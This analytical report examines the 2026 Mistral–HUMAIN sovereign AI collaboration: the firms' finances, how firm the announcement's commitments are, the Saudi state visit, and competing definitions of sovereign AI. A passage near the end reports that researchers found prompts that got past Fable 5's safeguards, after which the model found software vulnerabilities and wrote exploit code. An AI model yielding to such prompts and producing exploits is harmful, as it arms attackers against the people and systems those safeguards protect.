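# The Mistral and HUMAIN sovereign AI collaboration in Saudi Arabia

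## The two companies and what each lacked

On 24 August 2026, Mistral and HUMAIN announced a "strategic collaboration" in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East. Mistral is a French developer of AI models, and HUMAIN is an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025. The collaboration covers data centres, model development and sales of models to businesses. The companies put its size at "hundreds of millions of Euros", though most of what they described is still planned. In their announcement (Mistral, 2026), they present the deal as a response to growing demand for sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, models, computing and operation stay under the control of the customer or country that uses it.

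Mistral began by developing AI models and has been moving into data centres. HUMAIN, which began with state money and a very large building programme, now needs outside investors and paying customers.

### Mistral and its models

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Mensch and Lample were in the same year at the École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, and Lacroix came from the École Normale Supérieure, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). The company had 15 employees when it started work with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023. VentureBeat reported that it had 1,000 by May 2026.

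Its main product is the large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model consists mostly of numbers, known as parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions. Training can also mean adapting a finished model, as when a bank trains one further on its own contracts. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, such as when an employee of that bank asks for a summary of a contract. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the computing it needs grows with the number of users.

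Mistral became known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines and adapt it to its records, within the terms of the licence, without sending patient data off the premises. With a closed model, the hospital would send its requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company.

Running a model with open weights still requires hardware, however. Mistral presented its newest large model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 October. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), the model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at each step. That reduces computation, but the whole model must still fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, it would take up about a terabyte, so a customer would need several expensive AI chips working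 together to run it.

Mistral sells mainly to businesses and counts more than 125 large companies as customers, among them Airbus, the bank HSBC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* that the company earns its money from managed cloud versions of its models and from tools with which customers build their own models and AI agents. Customers can also run its ready-made agent, Vibe, on their own premises, which makes compliance easier in some regulated sectors. In August, Mistral wrote in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that most of its customers run its models inside their own data centres and cloud environments. Mistral was therefore already supplying AI to organisations that want to run it on infrastructure they control, well before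 it had anything to sell with HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia.

### Revenue, and how the June funding talks ended

The latest figure for Mistral's actual rather than projected revenue dates from February 2026, when Mensch told the *Financial Times* that the company's annualised run rate was "north of $400m", up from $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast News, 2026). A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. The figure therefore implies revenue of roughly $33 million a month at the time and does not mean that Mistral had booked $400 million.

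Mistral then gave two revenue targets that are hard to reconcile. In April, Deutscher notes, it forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year. In May it gave VentureBeat and others a target of €1 billion ($1.17 billion) for 2026. But even twelve months at $80 million would total $960 million, and Mistral expected to reach that monthly level only at the end of the year. Management may have raised its target within a few weeks, or the €1 billion may be a run rate. The February number is safer to use, though it is old for a company growing this fast.

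Investors have been less cautious. Mistral raised €105 million in its first round in June 2023, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised it since its founding. In September 2025 ASML led a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of roughly €20 billion, according to Dina (2026).

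Those talks succeeded, on slightly better terms than the reports had suggested. On 8 September 2026, Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. That valuation includes the new cash, so the investors valued the existing business at about €18 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, which Mistral called the largest equity round that any European technology company has completed. One of the two co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion. According to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, the European Commission set up the fund so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

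The HUMAIN announcement came after the first reports of the talks and fifteen days before the round closed. Mistral did not name HUMAIN or its owner among the investors, so it seems unlikely that the "hundreds of millions of Euros" are simply a Saudi share of that round.

### From models to data centres

At the Paris conference where Mistral gave its revenue target, Mensch said that a company supplying AI to businesses needs "to own the full stack". The stack runs from chips at the bottom to applications at the top, and Mistral lacked the bottom part.

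The industry usually measures data centre capacity in megawatts, because power supply and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can run. If one high-end AI chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, a megawatt can run about 500 chips and a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) can run half a million. This ratio changes with each generation of chips, so megawatts are at best a rough guide to computing power. A buyer also can't tell from a figure for planned megawatts how much capacity is running today.

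Mistral intends to build up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. On the day of Mensch's revenue disclosure in February, it announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres and computing in Sweden. Circlo, which is not the strongest source, reported that Mistral also raised $830 million from seven banks, its first debt financing, to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a site near Paris. If the whole loan went on chips, each would cost about $60,000. Two of the lenders, BNP Paribas and HSBC, are also Mistral customers.

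It is fairly clear that Mistral would take on this expense to get the computing capacity it needs for better models, whether or not it is close to catching its American rivals. Mensch credited Large 4's improvement to training on far more computing capacity than before, and told French radio in October that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching those rivals, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). That is a chief executive's forecast, made in the week of a product launch. FrenchWeb, though friendly to the company, described its competitors as better funded and often more advanced, and judged from Mistral's own preliminary results that Large 4 was not yet level with the best American systems.

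### HUMAIN

HUMAIN was created by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which manages about $900 billion. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the company in May 2025, the week President Trump visited the kingdom, to operate and invest across the AI business, according to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). Its chief executive is Tareq Amin.

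HUMAIN has four lines of business. It builds data centres, runs the computing infrastructure and cloud platforms inside them, develops models (chiefly ALLaM, an Arabic language model) and sells applications. By September 2026 the applications included a chatbot, a line of computers called Horizon and a product for businesses called Humain One, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). HUMAIN had also formed partnerships with many American companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

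HUMAIN's largest ambitions are in data centres. In their most recent joint statement, its owners set a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gives a different plan, of 1.9 gigawatts across Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. The 3-gigawatt target is more than six times the combined capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, which was 467 megawatts according to official figures that Hancock cites.

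Amid a cash squeeze and falling returns, the PIF has been pressing the companies it created, including HUMAIN, to draw less state money (Martin, 2026, *HUMAIN prepares to go public*). In October 2025 Amin said he aimed to list HUMAIN in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he advertised for a team to prepare the listing. The offering has no firm timetable or size yet. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on capital raising at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that the hard part is the order of events, since a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead.

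The listing is one of several ways HUMAIN is seeking outside money. Hancock cites a Bloomberg report that it wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for new data centres. Amin is also planning a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which will invest only in companies that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employing staff in the country. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. Nothing connects that fund to Mistral, but the condition shows how HUMAIN tries to fill its data centres, which Mistral agreed to "explore" using in the August announcement.

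### Aramco buys in

HUMAIN's ownership changed about ten weeks after the Mistral announcement. On 1 November 2026, PIF and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of HUMAIN and that PIF had kept the other 51%. PIF (2025) had announced in October 2025 that Aramco would take a "significant minority stake", based on a term sheet that Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* reported was non-binding. Mistral could therefore have known about the planned stake before its own announcement.

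*Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces the joint statement, which says that Aramco will contribute about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash to HUMAIN during 2026. The cash is meant to fund HUMAIN's growth rather than pay the PIF for its shares. Aramco will also contribute AI, computing and digital assets, which the statement does not list or price. A year earlier, Middle East AI News had identified Aramco's AI assets as its subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 inference chips from the American company Groq. It is reasonable to expect the contribution to include these, but the owners have not confirmed it.

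HUMAIN cannot be properly valued without a price for the assets. If 49% had cost $2.6 billion in cash alone, the whole company would be worth about $5.3 billion. The assets raise that figure by an unknown amount.

The change probably matters to Mistral more for sales than for control of HUMAIN. The PIF still has its majority, and both shareholders ultimately answer to the Saudi state. But Aramco plans to use HUMAIN's infrastructure and services in its industrial operations, which gives HUMAIN a very large customer with a stake in its success and gives companies that sell alongside HUMAIN a possible route to selling to Aramco.

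### What each could offer the other

Neither company has said what it was short of, so the fit between them is a matter of inference.

Mistral's clearest need was computing capacity. Its own building programme is in Europe and runs to 2030, while its rivals are training larger models now. HUMAIN could offer space in data centres that the Saudi state has strong reasons to see finished. It could also introduce Mistral to Saudi banks and ministries, because it belongs to the fund that owns much of the country's new industry. A French company selling to them on its own would start with few advantages. Money may also have been part of the attraction in August, though it became a weaker motive once Mistral had closed its funding round.

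HUMAIN's need is less obvious, because it already has its own model and more partners than most companies of its age. But it does not appear to have Mistral's record of getting AI into daily use at large, heavily regulated companies in several countries. Mistral would also be a useful tenant, because a foreign AI developer paying for Saudi capacity suggests demand beyond the state and state-owned companies. Investors will look for that sort of evidence in 2029.

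Some of what each company would contribute does not exist yet. Most of HUMAIN's gigawatts are still to be built, and the Arabic frontier models the partners have in mind are still to be trained. The companies' strategies are also in tension. Mensch wants Mistral to own the full stack, and HUMAIN announced in November that it will own its entire stack too, "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom" (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). If both succeed, each will need the other less. The collaboration may turn out to be mainly a stopgap until then, although a long contract for computing capacity, if the companies sign one, would be good evidence against that.

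## What was announced, and how firmly

The August announcement is a three-paragraph press release with a legal notice underneath. It contains no such contract, and nearly all of its statements about future work describe intentions. Mistral published it on its blog, and HUMAIN (2026) released the same three paragraphs from Riyadh through the press release service PR Newswire.

The companies "announced a strategic collaboration" but did not say they had signed anything. The phrase could describe a detailed contract, a two-page memorandum or an understanding between two chief executives. Some of the trade press used firmer language. According to Telecompaper's *Mistral AI and Humain partner to accelerate sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia*, the companies "signed a strategic agreement" and will develop models together under its terms. There may well be a signed document, since it would be odd to put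 a figure on a deal with nothing on paper, but neither company has published one or described its terms.

### What the verbs commit the companies to

The companies used their firmest wording for models. They said they "will pursue" the development and localization of advanced AI models, starting with cybersecurity and voice. Localization means adapting a model to a country's language, dialects, rules and uses. "Pursue" commits the companies only to working on these models, so they could keep their word without releasing one.

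The companies were more careful about Arabic, saying they "plan to develop" frontier models (those close to the best available anywhere) that perform strongly in the language. The difference in wording makes commercial sense, because adapting an existing Mistral model to Saudi call centres takes far less work than training a new frontier model. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN, Mistral Collaborate to Advance Sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia and Regionally*, HUMAIN's Tareq Amin described "plans to develop and localize frontier models" on X. His wording blurs the difference by presenting localization as a plan too.

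Sales are further off. The companies "plan to develop a joint go-to-market strategy" for regulated industries, such as banking and telecommunications, where law limits how data and systems are handled. The strategy would set out whom to sell to, at what price and through whose sales staff. It would apply only to Saudi Arabia, although the companies describe the collaboration as regional, and they named no customer.

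The loosest wording concerns the data centres. Mistral "will explore using" HUMAIN's infrastructure "to support growing local compute needs", so it could decide against using it and still have done what it said it would. Any account in which Mistral already runs its models in HUMAIN's data centres, or has reserved space there, goes beyond the text. Telecompaper overstated the announcement somewhat by reporting an agreement to build "sovereign artificial intelligence infrastructure", when the companies had not said that they would build anything. Middle East AI News kept the word "explore" in its report, but said in its analysis that Mistral had gained "a route into Gulf data centre capacity", which is fair if it means an option Mistral may not use.

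Oddly, Mistral gave this part the most prominence. Its blog version opens with a few lines missing from HUMAIN's version, which present the deal as the latest of several steps to increase access to local infrastructure. The earlier steps were an expanded partnership with Microsoft and the European Compute Unit, through which customers make multi-year commitments in return for access to capacity that Mistral builds in Europe. On its own, this introduction makes the Saudi collaboration look like a data centre deal.

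The rest of the release adds no commitments. Its second paragraph explains sovereign AI, mostly by describing what a customer "can" do, and the third describes a global shift towards partnerships of this kind. The last sentence is worded more firmly, stating that the collaboration "will support" innovation, performance and cost control, but nobody could check whether it had.

### The value

The companies gave the deal's size in one sentence: "This represents a collaboration in the hundreds of millions of Euros." The present tense makes the amount sound settled, but they did not say who pays whom, for what, or over how many years. Middle East AI News described the partnership as "worth" that much, which sounds like a contract price, and gave the amount once in euros and once in dollars.

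The sentence comes right after the two about models, so the money might be for developing them. But the next sentence begins "As part of the collaboration" and moves on to data centres, which suggests that "collaboration" means the whole deal. The wording allows at least four explanations.

- **Mistral buys computing from HUMAIN.** Renting thousands of AI chips for several years could easily cost this much. The difficulty is that Mistral has only said it will explore doing so, and the companies would have put a price on something Mistral has not decided to buy.
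- **HUMAIN buys models and services from Mistral.** This is Mistral's ordinary business. The choice of euros points faintly this way, because suppliers often quote prices in their own currency, though euros were also a natural choice for a deal timed to a state visit to France.
- **The figure adds up what both companies will spend on joint work.** It could include salaries, data and training runs, and no money would have to pass between them.
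- **The figure is the total business they expect.** It could then include sales to Saudi banks and ministries that have not agreed to buy anything, which would make it a forecast.

These explanations can also overlap. Suppose HUMAIN paid Mistral €200 million for models and Mistral paid HUMAIN €200 million for computing. The companies could truthfully describe a €400 million collaboration, although the two payments would cancel out. Neither company has published anything that settles which explanation is right.

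An investment in Mistral looks less likely than any of the four. The French Tech Journal (2026) does not name HUMAIN or the PIF among the new investors in the September round, and the announcement does not mention shares in either company.

The deal's importance to Mistral depends as much on the payment period as on the direction of payment. The smallest amount that fits the phrase is €200 million. If all of it went to Mistral over five years, it would come to €40 million a year, or about 12% of the company's annualised revenue in February (roughly €340 million), which would amount to having a good customer. Paid within one year, it would be nearly 60% of that revenue. The largest amount, about €900 million, would be more than two and a half times that revenue if paid in a single year, and would transform the company.

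Mistral was clearer when it announced a "multibillion dollar" deal with Microsoft in July 2026. The two companies did not disclose the exact value or the amount of computing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power* (2026). But they did say that Microsoft would use Mistral's infrastructure in Europe, which identifies what is being sold and who is buying it. A similar statement about the HUMAIN deal would have removed most of the uncertainty about its figure.

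### What the companies left out

The companies gave no power capacity, site, chip type or start date for the data centres. HUMAIN was more specific in October 2025, when it announced a programme with the American chip designer Qualcomm. It was targeting 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. That target isn't an order either, but outsiders can compare it with what HUMAIN installs, whereas the Mistral announcement gives them no target to use.

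The companies did not say how long the collaboration will last, though Mistral evidently has no general objection to publishing a duration. Its agreement with EDF, the French electricity company, runs for five years, as EDF (2026) announced in May. EDF also said that it will keep ownership of its data, which will be held either in its own data centres or in a sovereign cloud. That agreement covers engineering, maintenance and construction for new nuclear reactors, a narrower job than anything Mistral and HUMAIN have described, and terms are easier to write for narrow jobs.

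The most important gap is probably who will own the new models. Middle East AI News wrote that HUMAIN "gets frontier-grade, Arabic-capable models it can adapt and own". The companies wrote that models "can be adapted and owned on open weights", but that phrase comes from their general explanation of sovereign AI. It doesn't establish who will own the models they intend to develop together, or commit them to releasing those models' weights.

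Who profits from a jointly developed Arabic model would depend on who owns it. If Mistral owned it, Mistral could sell the model in Abu Dhabi or Cairo without HUMAIN. If HUMAIN owned it, Mistral would have helped to build a competitor to its own products. The companies could also share the rights, or each keep whatever it adds.

Mistral and HUMAIN also did not mention exclusivity, and their other known dealings make a broad form of it unlikely. Mistral already had a partnership covering the Middle East with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In September, Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) reported that the kingdom had turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model, which is hard to reconcile with any promise that Mistral would be the country's only foreign partner for such models. HUMAIN could still have promised Mistral something narrower,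 such as priority in voice or cybersecurity.

### The legal notice

The release ends with a notice about "forward-looking statements", which are statements about what a company expects to happen. Companies attach such notices to press releases so that investors cannot easily treat a plan as a promise. Most of this one is standard, including its warning that results may differ materially because of risks and uncertainties.

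The notice then gives "subsequent commercial agreements" as a more specific reason why results may differ. This phrase is the best evidence in the text of how far negotiations had got. It implies that the companies expected to sign further contracts after 24 August, and that those contracts could change what they had just announced. The release gives no prices, quantities or dates, which commercial agreements usually include.

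Mistral and HUMAIN may have had a binding agreement in August. Companies often sign a framework agreement first, which settles matters such as confidentiality and who leads on what, and then sign a separate contract for each purchase. The notice is equally consistent with a framework agreement and a statement of intent. In either case, the parts of the deal that cost money were probably still unsettled.

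In Mistral's published version, both companies disclaim any obligation to update the statements, while in HUMAIN's only HUMAIN does. The difference probably reflects only who published each version.

### The state visit

The timing may explain some of the vagueness. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made a state visit to France on 23 and 24 August, and Amin travelled with the Saudi delegation. On the second day, the crown prince and President Emmanuel Macron attended an investment roundtable in Paris, where AI and digital infrastructure was one of four themes for business leaders. A state visit gives companies a fixed date and an audience, so they have a reason to announce a deal before the legal work is finished.

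Contact between Mistral and the Saudi government went back at least a year. In July 2025 Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, met Mensch in Paris to discuss developing open-source language models, Saudi Gazette (2025) reported. They also discussed partnerships in generative AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, France Bolster Tech, Research Partnerships to Boost Innovation via AI*. On the same trip, Alswaha also met the defence company Thales and the French data protection authority. That account does not mention HUMAIN, which was then two months old, so the meeting shows early Saudi interest in Mistral rather than the start of this deal.

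The roundtable produced 21 agreements and memoranda of understanding between Saudi and French organisations, according to the Saudi Ministry of Investment's *HRH the Crown Prince, French President Attend Saudi-French Investment Roundtable Meeting* (2026). A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do but usually does not oblige them to do it.

It is unclear whether the Mistral deal was one of the 21. The ministry listed AI among the sectors but did not list the agreements. Middle East AI News reported that the companies made their announcement at the roundtable, so the deal may well have been included. But Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia, France deepen economic ties with 21 new agreements* leaves it out of its description of the main deals, though it includes an AI memorandum between Aramco Digital and the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Asharq Al-Awsat's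 *France Deepens Investment in Saudi Mega-Projects as Partnership Moves Beyond Oil* also includes that memorandum but not the Mistral deal, and puts the total at "more than 21". The governments' joint statement, reproduced in Riyadh Daily's *Joint Statement Issued at the Conclusion of HRH the Crown Prince's Visit* (2026), promises in general terms to deepen cooperation on AI and names neither Mistral nor HUMAIN.

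Being among the 21 would show that the companies had a document to sign, but it would not make the deal much firmer, because many of the others were exploratory.

The total reported for the visit doesn't show how much the deal is worth either. Semafor's *MBS' France visit spotlights growing economic ties* (2026) put the agreements at more than $10 billion and mentioned HUMAIN and Mistral alongside them. The Saudi newspaper Okaz had reported the same figure before the signing, attributing it to unnamed sources of the broadcaster Al Arabiya's business service.

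Two items total about $10.7 billion, enough to pass $10 billion whether the Mistral deal was worth €200 million, €900 million or nothing. One is a set of purchases by Aramco, mostly of drilling materials and steel pipes, worth about $3.7 billion. The other is a theme park and resort near Paris, which the Saudi developer Qiddiya would build for around €6 billion ($7 billion). Qiddiya and the French government have so far agreed only to "explore" that project. Such loose wording was normal that week, even for projects many times the size of the Mistral deal.

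### Since August

No follow-up to the deal was publicly known by early December 2026. Neither company is known to have announced a computing contract, a chosen data centre, a joint model or a first Saudi customer. Mistral's page about the deal still carried the August text on 10 November.

A little over three months is not long to negotiate a large computing contract, so the silence is only weak evidence that the deal has stalled. The companies said in August that they had no obligation to provide updates, and as private companies they can sign contracts without announcing them. HUMAIN's planned stock market listing could reveal more, because a prospectus normally has to describe contracts that are important to the business. But HUMAIN may not list until 2029, and would have to disclose the Mistral contracts only if they were large enough by then to matter to investors.

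## What Mistral means by sovereign AI

In August, Mistral and HUMAIN defined sovereign AI as AI that "keeps data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control", and listed what a customer should be able to do. They were less precise about the terms of their deal.

Because this definition refers to the "customer", a single bank can have sovereignty, whatever its government does and wherever its suppliers come from. Politicians usually treat sovereignty as something a country has. Defining it by customer suits Mistral, which sells mainly to businesses.

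### Four conditions

**Data can stay within boundaries the customer sets.** A bank might require account records to stay on its own network and therefore run the model there. When an employee asks the model for a list of late payers, Mistral receives neither the question nor the answer. Another customer might draw the boundary around a country or the EU. Even a loose boundary meets the condition, because the customer chooses it.

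**Customers can adapt open-weight models and own the result.** If the bank trains a downloaded model further on 20 years of its own loan records, it gets a new set of weights, stored as a file on its own disks. The bank could keep using that file if Mistral doubled its prices or went out of business. How fully the bank owns the file depends on the original model's licence, which may limit commercial use.

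**Training and inference can run where the customer chooses.** The bank might rent chips in Sweden for a few weeks to train a model, then run it in a data centre at its headquarters to answer employees' questions. The companies mention jurisdictions as well as infrastructure because a court or ministry with power over the operator can order it to hand over data or stop the service.

**The customer can improve the system without ceding control of the "learning loop" to an outside platform.** The companies don't explain this phrase, but it presumably refers to the cycle in which people use a system, someone records its mistakes, and engineers use those records to improve it. If claims handlers at an insurer corrected 500 of a model's draft decisions every working day, the insurer would have more than 100,000 examples of its employees' judgement after a year. An outside platform that held these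 corrections might train its own models on them or make them hard to move. If the insurer keeps them, it can train whichever model it adopts next on them.

The learning loop is probably the hardest of these to control. Storing data locally is fairly easy to arrange and check, but improving a model takes engineers who can test and retrain it, and most insurers employ few. Insurers that hire Mistral to do this will depend on its staff, even if they hold the data and weights themselves.

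### What the definition does not promise

People often use "sovereign AI" in three other senses: data residency, national self-sufficiency, and freedom from American suppliers. Data residency requires only that data stay in a particular country. National self-sufficiency means that a country builds every layer itself, from chips to applications. For a Dutch bank, self-sufficiency would rule out American suppliers, but the bank could have data residency alone, or avoid American suppliers without data residency or self-sufficiency. It could also meet Mistral's definition while lacking two of the three.

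| What the Dutch bank uses | Mistral's definition | Data residency | National self-sufficiency | No US suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Mistral model it has adapted, on Nvidia chips in its own Amsterdam data centre | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A closed American model that the developer runs in Amsterdam | No | Yes | No | No |
| A closed Chinese model that the developer runs on Chinese chips in Shanghai | No | No | No | Yes |

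Mistral's definition of sovereign AI is fairly typical for a company. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) notes that businesses tend to mean operational control, while governments' definitions range from "harder" (an entirely domestic stack) to "softer" (some strategic control over what they import). Most countries cannot afford an entirely domestic stack, but the softer approach may give them a false sense of security because foreign vendors keep their leverage. For computing alone, Stanford HAI distinguishes three tests: where the data centre is, which country its owner comes from and which country supplies the chips.

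Data residency offers limited protection, because some laws apply to the provider wherever it stores the data. Huynh (2026) gives two examples in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data they control, even if it is stored abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to help state intelligence work, including abroad. Malaysia hosts data centres run by both Amazon and Alibaba. If the US or Chinese government threatens to cut off its access to one provider, Malaysia can use the other, but data stored in the country is exposed to both laws. Huynh thinks Malaysia may have knowingly accepted that exposure so that it could switch providers.

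Mistral's definition also gives the state no particular role. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a framework with four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. Norms are a country's regulations, safety protocols and ethical guidelines. Mistral's conditions roughly cover the first three pillars. But a company that fully controls its AI system could use it in ways its government would like to prevent, so a ministry and a bank may want different things from the same "sovereign" system.

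### Cohere's version, and the catch-all problem

Aidan Gomez, who runs Mistral's Canadian competitor Cohere, said that "domestically controlled infrastructure is the first piece of the puzzle" (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). On this view, a domestic company has to control the chips, power and data centres, because otherwise a foreign firm or regulator could cut off access. A customer that freely chose to run an open-weight model on an American company's cloud would meet Mistral's condition on infrastructure but not Gomez's.

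In practice the two companies are closer than this suggests. Cohere also sells models that customers run on their own machines, even offline, and it cannot revoke them. Gomez accepts that most countries will never own every layer, and he wants democracies to share capacity and back a few "champions", presumably including Cohere. Both companies define sovereignty in a way that favours what they sell, which is a reason to look at the conditions rather than the word "sovereign".

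Nolan calls "sovereign AI" something of a catch-all. Some people use it for the ability to train frontier models from scratch, and others merely for keeping sensitive information inside a country's borders. Governments and companies can therefore claim progress without committing to the demanding versions. A ministry that moves its files to a local data centre can use the same label as one that trains and runs its own model. Mistral is less open to this criticism than most because it has published conditions. But those conditions describe what customers can do, and nothing stops Mistral from selling a "sovereign" product that meets only one of them.

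The best survey of the market, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), reviews what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. Meinhardt and colleagues found that these products give countries more control over data and computing, but often change how countries depend on the American companies instead of ending that dependence. Critics call this "sovereignty washing". Smaller providers around the world rarely use "sovereign" to mean fully domestic either, and they usually still need American chips. The researchers consider open-weight models a meaningful way to reduce dependence on a model's developer, which supports the part of Mistral's case that most distinguishes it from OpenAI. Their institute takes money from several of the American companies they criticise, so they had no obvious reason to judge those companies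 harshly.

### The package of 11 August

Thirteen days before the HUMAIN announcement, Mistral AI (2026) showed what it was ready to sell by introducing products and plans under the heading of AI sovereignty.

Regional endpoints let customers choose whether inference runs in Europe or in the United States. However, Mistral allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" outside the chosen region to sub-processors, which are other companies that handle data on its behalf. A customer that needs strict data residency would have to check what those transfers contain. A customer in Riyadh could not choose its own region, so it would have to run the model itself, use a partner's service or wait for Mistral to find capacity nearby.

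The Priority Tier, still in public preview in August, gives customers a contractual guarantee of uptime and their own limits on how many requests they can send. Guaranteed uptime matters to a bank whose call centre can't run without the model. The tier is less closely tied to sovereignty, since ordinary cloud companies also sell uptime guarantees, though Mistral said it was the only European AI lab to offer both a guarantee and a choice of region.

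Mistral also said it would host open models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026), customers could use Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex coding without needing a separate cloud provider or compliance procedure for each. Amazon's Bedrock service already worked similarly.

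Using a Chinese model fits Mistral's own definition of sovereignty, though it looks odd for a company selling European independence. Mistral runs the model itself, so Z.ai does not see the requests and cannot withdraw Mistral's copy, and China's intelligence law gives Beijing little power over a service that no Chinese company operates. Customers would still get any biases or flaws Z.ai had trained into the model, and would depend on Z.ai to publish the next version. The choice also suggests that Mistral did not think its own models were the best open ones for every job.

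The most ambitious part was the European Compute Unit (ECU), which gives customers access to new capacity in return for multi-year commitments. Mistral pools these commitments to support building data centres that no customer could secure alone. Customers can switch uses, for instance from training to inference, as their needs change. Mistral presumably also finds it easier to borrow against signed commitments than against a forecast.

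TechCentral.ie names six participants: the travel technology company Amadeus, ASML, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, the software company Factory and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts. Mistral published endorsements from the heads of all but Capgemini, but none said how much they would spend. Factory's chief executive talked about access to open models but didn't mention a commitment to buy capacity. ASML was already a large shareholder in Mistral, so its support is weaker evidence of outside demand than the others'.

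Buying ECUs can also increase one kind of control while reducing another. A company that buys them secures scarce computing capacity but ties itself to Mistral's infrastructure for years. It could move its model weights elsewhere, but would probably still have to pay for the ECUs.

Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, went well beyond Mistral's definition in his endorsement. "Innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe," he said. He was describing self-sufficiency, which Mistral was not offering. In the same post, Mistral announced that it would host a Chinese model.

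Mistral closed the post by extending the argument beyond Europe. It wrote that "the same challenge exists everywhere" and that the path would differ by region but rest on the same foundations: operational control, a choice of models and assured access to computing. The company had already offered its infrastructure to countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia that wanted an alternative to American and Chinese providers in *Mistral Compute* (2025), published fourteen months earlier. But the package itself included nothing that would run in the Middle East, and the HUMAIN deal was Mistral's next announcement on the subject.

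### The June 2026 directive

Mistral's argument had become much easier to make two months earlier, when the US government showed it could cut off foreigners' access to an American model overnight.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US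 foreigner ban* that earlier US export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

The Commerce Department's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models, including some of its competitors', could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in making that claim, but it did name the models it had tested.

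Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show a user's nationality. The order covered a German engineer working in Chicago but not an American working in Berlin, and both might have used the same company account. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

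The order made no exception for allies. The British government asked for one, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO lost its access to Mythos 5 without notice. The EU negotiated with the White House over a private company's product. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it relies too heavily on particular models.

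France made the most concrete change. According to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June that the government would adopt an AI model based on Mistral's technology. He argued that France could not depend on the goodwill of certain partners. He also said that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American software company Palantir.

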